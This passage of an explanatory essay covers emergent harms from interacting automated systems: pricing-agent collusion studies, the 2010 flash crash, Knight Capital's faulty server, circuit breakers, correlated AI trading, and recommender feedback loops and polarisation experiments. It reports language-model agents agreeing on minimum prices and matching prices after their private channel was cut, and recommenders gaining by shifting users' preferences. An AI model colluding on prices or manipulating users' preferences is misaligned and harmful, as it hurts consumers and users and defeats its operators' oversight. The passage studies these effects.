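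The agents sometimes warned against price wars in their notes. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. With a sentence about undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. The swap also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't easily explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

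The researchers repeated the GPT-4 experiment in February 2026 with the newer GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, which gives a Δ of about 43%. These models are narrow only in the task they were given, and their training data presumably included a lot about price wars, so their high prices are weaker evidence about limited components than the Q-learning programs' high prices are.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar game with three to eight agents. All had the same wholesale cost, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

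Anthropic also counts this price matching as collusion, but matching alone is weak evidence of it. Sellers with the same costs would also match prices if they competed fully, though the prices would be lower than if they colluded, and the report doesn't give the prices. It does note that copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which could produce matching prices without coordination.

Real competitors will often use different models and have different information. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much these differences matter, mostly with agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

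| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient and a short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data on prices | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these differences weaken collusion, but variety does not reliably prevent it. Lee ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies. Four Claude agents earned 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, four Gemini agents earned 72%, and four DeepSeek agents earned 24%. A market with one agent of each kind, including GPT, earned 2%. But two Claude and two Gemini agents together earned 92%, more than either model earned with only its own copies.

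### Matching prices and group goals

Some evidence supports describing such sellers as one agent seeking a high joint profit. In 92% of the runs by Calvano and colleagues, the two programs returned to their usual prices from every possible starting point. Anthropic's agents still matched prices after losing their private channel, which resembles a group finding another way to the same result.

The description fits other results poorly, though. When one firm had lower costs than the other, a single owner would have moved sales towards the lower-cost firm, but the Q-learning programs divided the gains in favour of the higher-cost one. In 4 of Lee's 20 markets with only Gemini agents, all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. A group seeking joint profit would have lowered its prices. Each seller earned less than half of what it would have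 earned under competition, but the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

In the cases where prices did bring high profits, sellers pursuing their own profit and responding to each other's prices is enough to explain the result. Anthropic's agents had that goal from the start, and a public board gave them all they needed to match prices. So pricing programs are good evidence that a combination of systems can be hazardous, but little evidence that the combination has a goal of its own.

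### The law

Competition law is hard to apply to this kind of harm because it generally requires an agreement, as Lee noted in October 2026. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the competition statutes of most jurisdictions. Authorities have more grounds to act when firms share information. According to Keppo and colleagues, the US Justice Department targeted shared information in its case against RealPage, which makes pricing software for landlords. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, an official in the department, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His warning implies that firms should understand their software, but it doesn't settle whether they are liable when separate programs arrive at high prices without any agreement.

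## How did ordinary trading programs produce the flash crash?

The two booksellers on Amazon changed their prices once a day, which left time for somebody to step in. Trading programs can respond to each other in milliseconds. On 6 May 2010, US share prices had already fallen by about 4% amid worries about European government debt. They then fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, without any news to explain it, and recovered almost as fast.

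The staffs of two federal regulators, the SEC (shares) and the CFTC (futures), published a joint report that October. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary. Much of the report concerns the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall. One contract was worth about $55,000 on the day of the crash. SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, trades like a share and normally moves in step with the E-mini.

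### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

By early afternoon, waiting orders to buy E-minis had already shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect against losses on shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order would be completed.

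The same company had made a sale at least this large within the previous year. For that sale, it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

| Time (New York) | Events |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. Fast traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs buy. |
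| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000. The E-mini and SPY each fall about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The E-mini falls another 1.7%, to 1,056. |
| 2:45:28 | Waiting buy orders are down to fewer than 1,050 contracts. The exchange stops E-mini trading for five seconds. |
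| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon rises. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares trade at absurd prices, as low as a penny. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the plunge. |

### Volume without buyers

Selling a fixed share of trading volume is usually sensible, because when many people are trading, the market can absorb a larger sale without much effect on the price. The rule fails when the extra volume comes from traders who don't intend to keep what they buy.

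Suppose the fund sells 100 contracts to a fast trader, who resells them to a second, and so on until the same contracts have changed hands five times. The exchange records a volume of 500, and the program then sells another 45 contracts, which is 9% of 500, even though nobody has yet bought the first 100 to keep.

This loop grows by itself only if each contract changes hands more than about 11 times, because 11.1 × 9% is one, the same threshold as in the booksellers' spiral. If each contract changes hands five times, the loop dies out, but the program still sells about 1.8 times as much as the rest of the market's volume would have triggered. The loop could therefore cause harm without growing by itself, by speeding up the sale while buyers were leaving.

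Trading volume was a poor guide to the number of buyers that afternoon. Between 2:30 and 3:00, E-mini volume was ten times its average, according to CFTC staff figures in FIA's *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee*, a futures industry publication. Meanwhile, waiting buy orders fell to less than 1% of their morning level. Investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. The fast traders wouldn't fill the gap of roughly 30,000, since together they rarely held more than three or four thousand contracts.

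The size of the sale alone can't explain the crash. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 in about the next six minutes, more than twice as fast. But prices rose during those minutes because buyers had returned.

### How the fall reached individual shares

Arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares. They bought E-minis that had become cheap and at the same time sold SPY or the underlying shares, which pushed those prices down too. Such trades normally keep prices in the two markets consistent.

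Many firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped trading after an unusually large price move. A firm had good reasons to stop, since the prices might be data errors, the exchange might later cancel the trades, or there might be terrible news the firm hadn't heard yet. But when many firms stopped or cut back at once, sellers of some shares found hardly any buyers.

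The orders that remained included stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. Some of these sold at stub quotes, placeholder prices such as one cent that market makers post because they must always quote a price. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

A stop-loss order protects an investor only if somebody is willing to buy near the current price, and a stub quote is harmless only if nobody trades at it. Both conditions failed at the same time, and more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening. They were a small part of the market, since over 98% of shares traded were within 10% of their 2:40 price.

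### Fast traders behaved as usual

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined confidential records of E-mini trades by more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as market makers.

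Those 16 accounts did about 34% of all trading on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. The fund's order was more than twelve times as large as anything the two groups were used to holding.

The researchers then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price. While prices fell, this relationship changed for the market makers, but the researchers found little sign that it changed for the high-frequency traders. High-frequency traders also tended to trade just before a price moved. On the days before the crash, they made 34% of all purchases that accepted a waiting offer to sell, but 58% of the last such purchases before the price rose and only 15% of the first ones after it rose. They behaved similarly on 6 May.

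This is good evidence that the fast traders' programs did not malfunction. A regulator who tested them earlier that week would have seen much the same behavior as during the crash. It isn't evidence that they were harmless, and an earlier version of the paper (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) concluded that the fast traders had made the fall worse. The records also omit orders that never led to a trade, so they would show little sign that a trader had cancelled its offers to buy.

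The case for blaming the fund's program is stronger, because it had no minimum price. The seller argued in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day. Like the program, that comparison wrongly treats volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. A minimum price would probably have limited the damage. Still, an engineer testing the program on a recording of an earlier day's trading might have found nothing wrong, because the volume in a recording doesn't rise when the program sells.

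### Broken links between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, put more weight on arbitrage. If arbitrage stops linking futures and shares, a large seller can reach only the buyers in one market, and the price there has to fall further to attract them. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen reports that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. At one point the E-mini was on sale for over 1% less than SPY buyers were bidding. Yueshen estimates that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling in a market cut off from the others.

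Menkveld and Yueshen date the break in the link to about 2:44:27, when the E-mini had already been falling steeply for three minutes. The break could help explain the collapse in the last 15 seconds before the pause, but not how the plunge began. They call their evidence "suggestive".

*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined whether communication between the exchanges had broken down. Until the pause, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange kept responding to E-mini trades within about eight milliseconds, so the connection was working. The paper suggests that arbitrageurs had instead reached limits on how much they could hold. An arbitrageur who keeps buying futures and selling shares is protected overall, but builds up a large position on each exchange, and the firms that guarantee its trades cap those positions. If this is right, caps meant to keep each trader safe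 together stopped the arbitrage that linked the markets. This explanation would make the crash a clearer case of emergent risk than the official account does, because it doesn't depend on a badly chosen selling program.

Another possible explanation is that market makers left to avoid losing money to better-informed traders, whose orders are called toxic order flow. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara reported in 2011 that their measure of toxicity was abnormally high in the hours before the crash. But Andersen and Bondarenko found in 2014 that the measure peaked after the crash and mostly reflected how heavy trading was. Either way, market makers that leave to avoid losses are doing what their owners want, so this explanation also doesn't require a faulty program.

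### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

One trader did break the law that day. Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, placed large orders to sell E-minis and cancelled them before anyone could accept, a practice known as spoofing. Such orders may make other traders think many people want to sell. According to the CFTC (2016), Sarao admitted to manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in a related criminal case.

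However, Aldrich and colleagues think the fund's sale and the nervous market are enough to explain the crash without Sarao's manipulation. They measured how the E-mini's price responded to this kind of order on 34 days. Sarao's usual set of fake orders, 2,400 contracts placed some way above the market price, was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). In the crash, the price fell by about 500 basis points before the pause.

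An average over 34 days can't rule out an unusual reaction on one of them. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that some program may have been set up to detect orders like Sarao's and left the market when they appeared. There would then be a culprit, but the harm would still have depended on how other people's programs reacted to his orders.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". That still seems right. Every explanation allows that someone may have behaved badly or carelessly, but none explains how that behavior led to a market-wide crash without the reactions of many other traders.

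### Knight Capital's faulty server

A single firm's faulty software can also cause a trading disaster. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of old code on one of its own servers.

Knight's router took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left it in place. In 2005 the company moved the counter elsewhere in the code and never retested Power Peg. If the function ran again, it would no longer stop when an order was complete.

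In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician didn't copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders arrived with that signal on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, involving 397 million shares.

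Connections between components played some part here too. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Even so, one test order sent to the eighth server would have revealed the fault, with no other traders involved. Daniel Hawke, an SEC enforcement official, advised firms to ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned (SEC, 2013). That advice could have saved Knight, but it would have been less useful before the flash crash, in which programs did damage while working as their owners intended.

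### Pauses and price bands

The five-second pause was an automatic safeguard of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades. It stopped trading when a chain of stop-loss orders would move the price by more than six index points, about 0.6% at the time. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed.

According to the joint report, this pause, which stopped buyers and sellers together, gave buyers time to return. The firms' own pauses had the opposite effect on individual shares, because a firm that stops alone removes its buy orders while others continue to sell.

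Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the exchange's pause ended the crash. The largest gaps between E-mini and SPY prices came afterwards, from about 2:46:30, and normal links between the markets did not return until about 2:55. They also noticed that public reports of SPY trades had been arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label the reports as late, and the recovery started right after. They call this finding preliminary, and the regulators did not think delayed data was the main cause. With only one recovery to study, the evidence for any one explanation is weak.

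US regulators soon introduced pauses for individual shares. From June 2010, trading in an S&P 500 company's shares stopped for five minutes if their price had moved 10% in the previous five. Moise (2023) notes that this caused too many halts in large companies' shares, some because of mistaken trades, and that trading often restarted badly.

In 2013 a system called limit up-limit down began to replace these pauses. It sets a band around a share's recent average price, typically 5% either way for a large company, and blocks trades outside it. A band like this would have prevented Accenture shares from selling for a penny. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The SEC explains in the Federal Register (2024) that the pause is for cases where the share's value really has changed.

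It is harder to show that the bands also calm the market. *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2019) cites SEC economists who found that the bands reduced extreme, short-lived price swings, but the result depended on the method. The system has also interrupted trading needlessly. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that trading pauses fell by more than 75% after the exchanges changed how they chose the day's first reference price for some securities.

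The bands also don't guarantee that people can trade. In a "straddle state", the best offer to buy or sell lies outside the band, so nobody can accept it, but trading doesn't pause. According to the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, some securities can spend a significant part of the day in this state.

Stopping the whole market may have drawbacks. According to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility*, researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders who normally supply buy and sell offers were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in one share.

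### AI traders with the same model or data

The worst prices of 6 May came from many firms withdrawing at the same time. In a correlated failure like this, components fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose ten firms each stop trading on 5% of turbulent days. If their decisions were independent, all ten would stop together about once in ten trillion such days (0.05¹⁰). If all ten followed the same output from one model, they would stop together on 5% of turbulent days. Real firms fall between these cases, because even those with different software watch the same prices.

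Shared data can have a similar effect without a shared model. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and share prices briefly crashed. Trading programs that react quickly to news are useful to their owners, but if hundreds of them read the same false report, they may all sell within seconds.

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of advanced AI in trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, particularly if they relied on the same few models or data sources. It also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make such stress more likely. Neither warning was a finding about a past crash.

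Some early experiments are more reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models play a trading game that economists had used to study herding among people. The models relied more on their own information and followed other traders less than the human players did, although they herded when herding was profitable and the researchers had told them to maximise profit.

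That reduces one danger, but each trader in the game receives its own information. Copies of one model that all read the same news could still sell at the same moment, even if they ignored each other.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found a related effect in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In a simulated market, trading programs that learned by trial and error earned more than they would have under competition, without communicating. In some conditions they did this by punishing rivals that traded too aggressively, much as the pricing programs punished price cuts. In others they made no such threats, but all had learned in the same flawed way and so traded too cautiously on the information they had. This made market prices less informative.

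## Do recommender systems and their users form loops that nobody chose?

Recommender systems are the programs that choose what people see on social networks and video sites. Unlike trading programs, which react mostly to one another, they react to people, who react in turn to what they see.

About 42 million daily users of Twitter, now X, write some 400 million posts a day but each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A typical platform removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidate posts for each user, ranks them and places advertisements between them.

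A ranking model predicts how a user will respond to each post it could show. An engagement measure determines which responses count, such as clicks, replies or minutes watched. An auction sells advertising space, which makes users' attention worth money. Creators tend to make more of whatever has attracted an audience. The platform then trains the next version of its ranking model on users' clicks, replies and choices of whom to follow. Those data contain little about posts that the previous version ranked too low for anyone to see.

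### Two equally good songs

Suppose a site offers two songs, A and B, that everyone likes equally. Each song starts with one recorded click. The site shows each visitor one song, picked at random in proportion to the clicks so far, and every visitor clicks on the song they see. The first visitor is equally likely to get either song. If that visitor gets A, the next one has a two-thirds chance of getting A.

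After two visitors, A has gained two clicks with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, it has gained none with probability 1/3, so it has gained exactly one with probability 1/3. More generally, a particular order of n clicks, k of them on A, has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. A therefore gains exactly k clicks with probability 1/(n + 1), for every k from 0 to n. After 99 visitors, A is as likely to have gained all 99 clicks as exactly 50.

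Each new click is a smaller fraction of the total than the one before, so A's share eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. In half of all runs, one song ends up with at least three quarters of the clicks. Someone who saw only the final figures would probably think that song was better.

The outcome changes if the site favours the leader more or less strongly.

| The site shows songs in proportion to | How often it shows a song with two thirds of the clicks | Long-run result |
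|---|---|---|
| The square root of their clicks | 59% | Half the clicks each |
| Their clicks | 67% | Any split, all equally likely |
| The square of their clicks | 80% | One song gets almost everything |

Neither the site's rule nor the visitors would produce a winner alone. The visitors have no favourite, and if an engineer tested the rule on a fixed record of one click for each song, it would show both songs equally often.

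In real feeds, new posts keep arriving and better ones attract more clicks, which limits a post's early lead. But feeds also rank posts in a list, and people mostly click near the top. The simulations in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) use a formula, based on observed click rates, that gives tenth place only about 16% of the weight of first place.

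### Narrower choices

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user chose one item based on their own taste and the item's place in the recommender's list. They compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that had access to users' true tastes. They measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen.

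A recommender can narrow what people choose without changing their preferences. In one study, when the recommender was trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under an ideal recommender, and then the difference faded. When it was retrained at every step, their choices kept growing more alike without a matching increase in benefit to users. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to a similar user's.

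Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change as well. They represent a user's interest in an item by a number, μ. In the simplest version, μ becomes (1 + k)μ + b each time the user sees the item. Interest stays constant if μ equals −b/k, and each showing multiplies its distance from that value by 1 + k. If k is positive, interest moves further and further from −b/k, and if k is between −2 and 0, it settles there. The two booksellers' price spiral had the same kind of threshold.

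They also proved a version with random variation. If a site shows an item without end, interest in it will certainly run off to an extreme, provided that a strong liking grows on average by more than some fixed amount per showing and a strong dislike deepens in the same way. (The theorem also needs some milder conditions, such as a limit on the size of each change.)

In their simulation, a user saw five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. All the recommenders except a random one soon concentrated on five items. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly pushed those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn from clicks, so more accurate predictions made the problem worse. Constantly adding new items and continuing to show some at random slowed or sometimes stopped the process.

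These results depend on the assumption that people like something more after seeing it, if they liked it to begin with. People also get bored, which corresponds to a negative k. The simulation's settings meant that clicking on about half of the items lowered the user's interest in them, and that interest would tend to return to the middle. The paper's statement that interest in every simulated item goes to an extreme therefore seems to be a mistake.

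Evidence from real sites is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of the film site MovieLens, where both the recommendations and the films people engaged with became less varied over time. During the 2020 US election, researchers replaced some users' ranked Facebook feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that those users then saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, which suggests that the ranking had narrowed their feeds.

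On X, however, ranking increased the share of conservative posts in Democrats' feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that these made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' ranked feeds, compared with 5.4% in their chronological ones.

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 automated accounts to follow YouTube's recommendations. Partisan accounts received videos that matched their politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew closer as they followed more recommendations. The videos didn't become meaningfully more extreme in ideology, but a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels. An audit like this can find where the recommendations lead, but an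 automated account keeps following them when a person might have stopped.

So narrowing does happen on some sites, but it isn't a general effect of ranking.

### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its audience easier to predict, for example by driving away people with unusual tastes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a program's effect on its own future inputs. Such a shift can be harmless or even useful, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents the crash it predicted.

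An obvious precaution is to reward the recommender only for the next click, so that it gains nothing from a change whose benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues showed that this can fail, using a simple game in which one action scores half a point more than the other now but lowers the next turn's score by a full point. A short-sighted learner should always take the immediate gain, and ordinary short-sighted learners almost always did.

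The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, learners often gave up the immediate gain. Each learner still trained only on its present reward, but those that happened to give up the gain tended to have higher scores at selection, so more copies of them survived.

On a simulated news site, the same selection step improved accuracy but also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Because the researchers built the site so that any article at the top increased interest in its topic, the experiment shows only that selection can speed up such changes. Moving learners between copies of the environment largely solved the problem in the game but not on the news site. A company that tries several rankings and keeps the one with the best monthly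 figures may be unintentionally running a similar selection step.

Some companies deliberately train for long-term engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated both approaches. They made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, which gave a recommender an incentive to move other users towards those preferences. They then scored the recommendations against users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random items.

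| Recommender | Score by preferences at the time | Score by original preferences | Score by preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender was the best of the three by the usual standard, engagement at the time, but its recommendations were worth about nothing when judged by the users' original preferences. The penalty removed most of this effect and reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that a company might be reluctant to accept.

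Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much of it occurs in practice. Experiments on real feeds can show that a feed changes people, but they haven't shown that a ranking model gained engagement by changing them. Even if a model did, the incentive would belong to a single trained program, so it would not be the kind of group goal that Hammond and colleagues describe.

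### More outrage in the feed

Whether ranking amplifies certain posts is easier to test, because researchers can compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. Bluesky, a social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), a team led by William Brady randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.

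The third feed reduced the influence of frequent posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear. Its users saw less outrage, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

These results are good evidence of amplification but weaker evidence of a loop. The engagement feed made users think their network was more hostile to political opponents, but it didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. If the feed had been changing users' behaviour in ways that shaped later rankings, some change should have appeared in those measures, although eight weeks may be too short to see it.

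Angry replies may create one such loop. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that Democrats on X often reply to posts they object to. The ranking treats a reply as engagement and shows them more such posts, which leads to more replies. Replying is reasonable, and so is counting replies as interest, but together they may fill a feed with posts the user dislikes. The data fit this explanation, but as the paper notes, no experiment has tested it yet.

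A skew in a feed can also come from a company's choice of what to promote, rather than from a loop. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that TikTok's recommendations to automated accounts leaned Republican. The researchers calculated what those accounts would have seen if only views, likes, comments and similar figures had mattered, and found that these figures didn't explain the skew. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 automated accounts, found that YouTube's recommendations leaned left, so engagement ranking evidently doesn't favour the same party on every platform.

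### Small effects on political attitudes

Seeing more political or hostile posts does not necessarily change people's opinions. In the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, the chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on the platforms and changed what they saw, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 Facebook users and also found no change in attitudes (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

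*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports a similar result from four experiments on a copy of YouTube's interface. More partisan suggestions had no detectable polarising effect on the nearly 9,000 participants, but the experiments couldn't rule out effects from long exposure or on small vulnerable groups.

Later experiments did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings that favoured constructive posts or added reliable news. Gauthier and colleagues paid X users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, regardless of which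 they had used before. The first two experiments measured feelings towards the political parties on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Users | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards opponents |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder towards opponents |
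| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between feelings for the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No significant effect |

(The numbers of users include the control groups.)

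The effects on hostility are small. Stray and colleagues note that the gap between Americans' feelings for the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so their rankings reversed about two and a half years of growth. They found no significant change in support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences. The estimate of 2.1 degrees is uncertain, with a 95% range from 0.15 to 4.06.

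In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one had no effect on hostility between the parties, but it did change opinions on particular issues. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33.4% to 40.9%.

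The ranked feed also changed whom people followed. Of those who switched to it, 11.7% followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Conservative accounts also made up a larger share of the posts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched, by nine percentage points. The ranking had therefore changed the list of accounts people followed, which still affected what appeared in their feeds when the ranking was off.

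People who turn off a ranked feed still follow the accounts it helped them find, which could explain why switching the ranking off did nothing, both on X and in the 2020 experiments. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also react differently from those who hadn't. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and education but couldn't rule out differences in personality.

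Ranking can therefore shift some political views, usually slightly. None of these experiments supports the claim that feeds are the main cause of political polarisation.

### Are users responsible for most of it?

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, call it a common misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic that found people's own choices contributed more than the algorithm to echo chambers on Facebook. On this view, platforms mostly give people what they would have looked for anyway.

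A simulation supports part of this objection. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built a minimal social network whose users were language models with different personalities. They could post, repost and follow one another, and the site had no elaborate ranking algorithm. It still produced echo chambers, a small elite with most of the attention, and disproportionate influence for extreme users. Six proposed remedies, including a chronological feed, brought only modest improvements and made some outcomes worse. (Language models have read a great deal about social media, so they may have partly imitated behaviour they had learned about rather than shown that it arises from the network.)

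If the simulation is right, removing the ranking model wouldn't remove the problem. A loop can still run without a sophisticated ranking model, and no single user intends its result. Reposts make an account more visible, visibility brings followers, and followers produce more reposts, much like the loop that clicks created for the two songs.

The results from X also make it hard to divide responsibility between users and algorithms. Users follow some accounts because an earlier ranking led them to, so a study that counts every follow as the user's own choice will overstate the users' role. The objection that demand matters still holds, since users had to find those accounts interesting enough to follow.

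The field experiments also leave out part of the system, because they changed the feeds of a few thousand people while creators and everyone else carried on as before. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because journalists and politicians might then write differently to reach an audience. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the same point about the 2020 experiments, which couldn't detect whether ranking had changed what people posted. To find out, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities, including creators, and compare them with communities where it didn't.

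## What does a scaffold add to a language model?

A recommender system affects people only through what it shows them. A language model alone can do even less, because it takes in text, returns text and then stops. It can write an email, but it needs a scaffold to send it. The scaffold then adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for the next step.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts, observes the outcome and repeats.

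### One task, step by step

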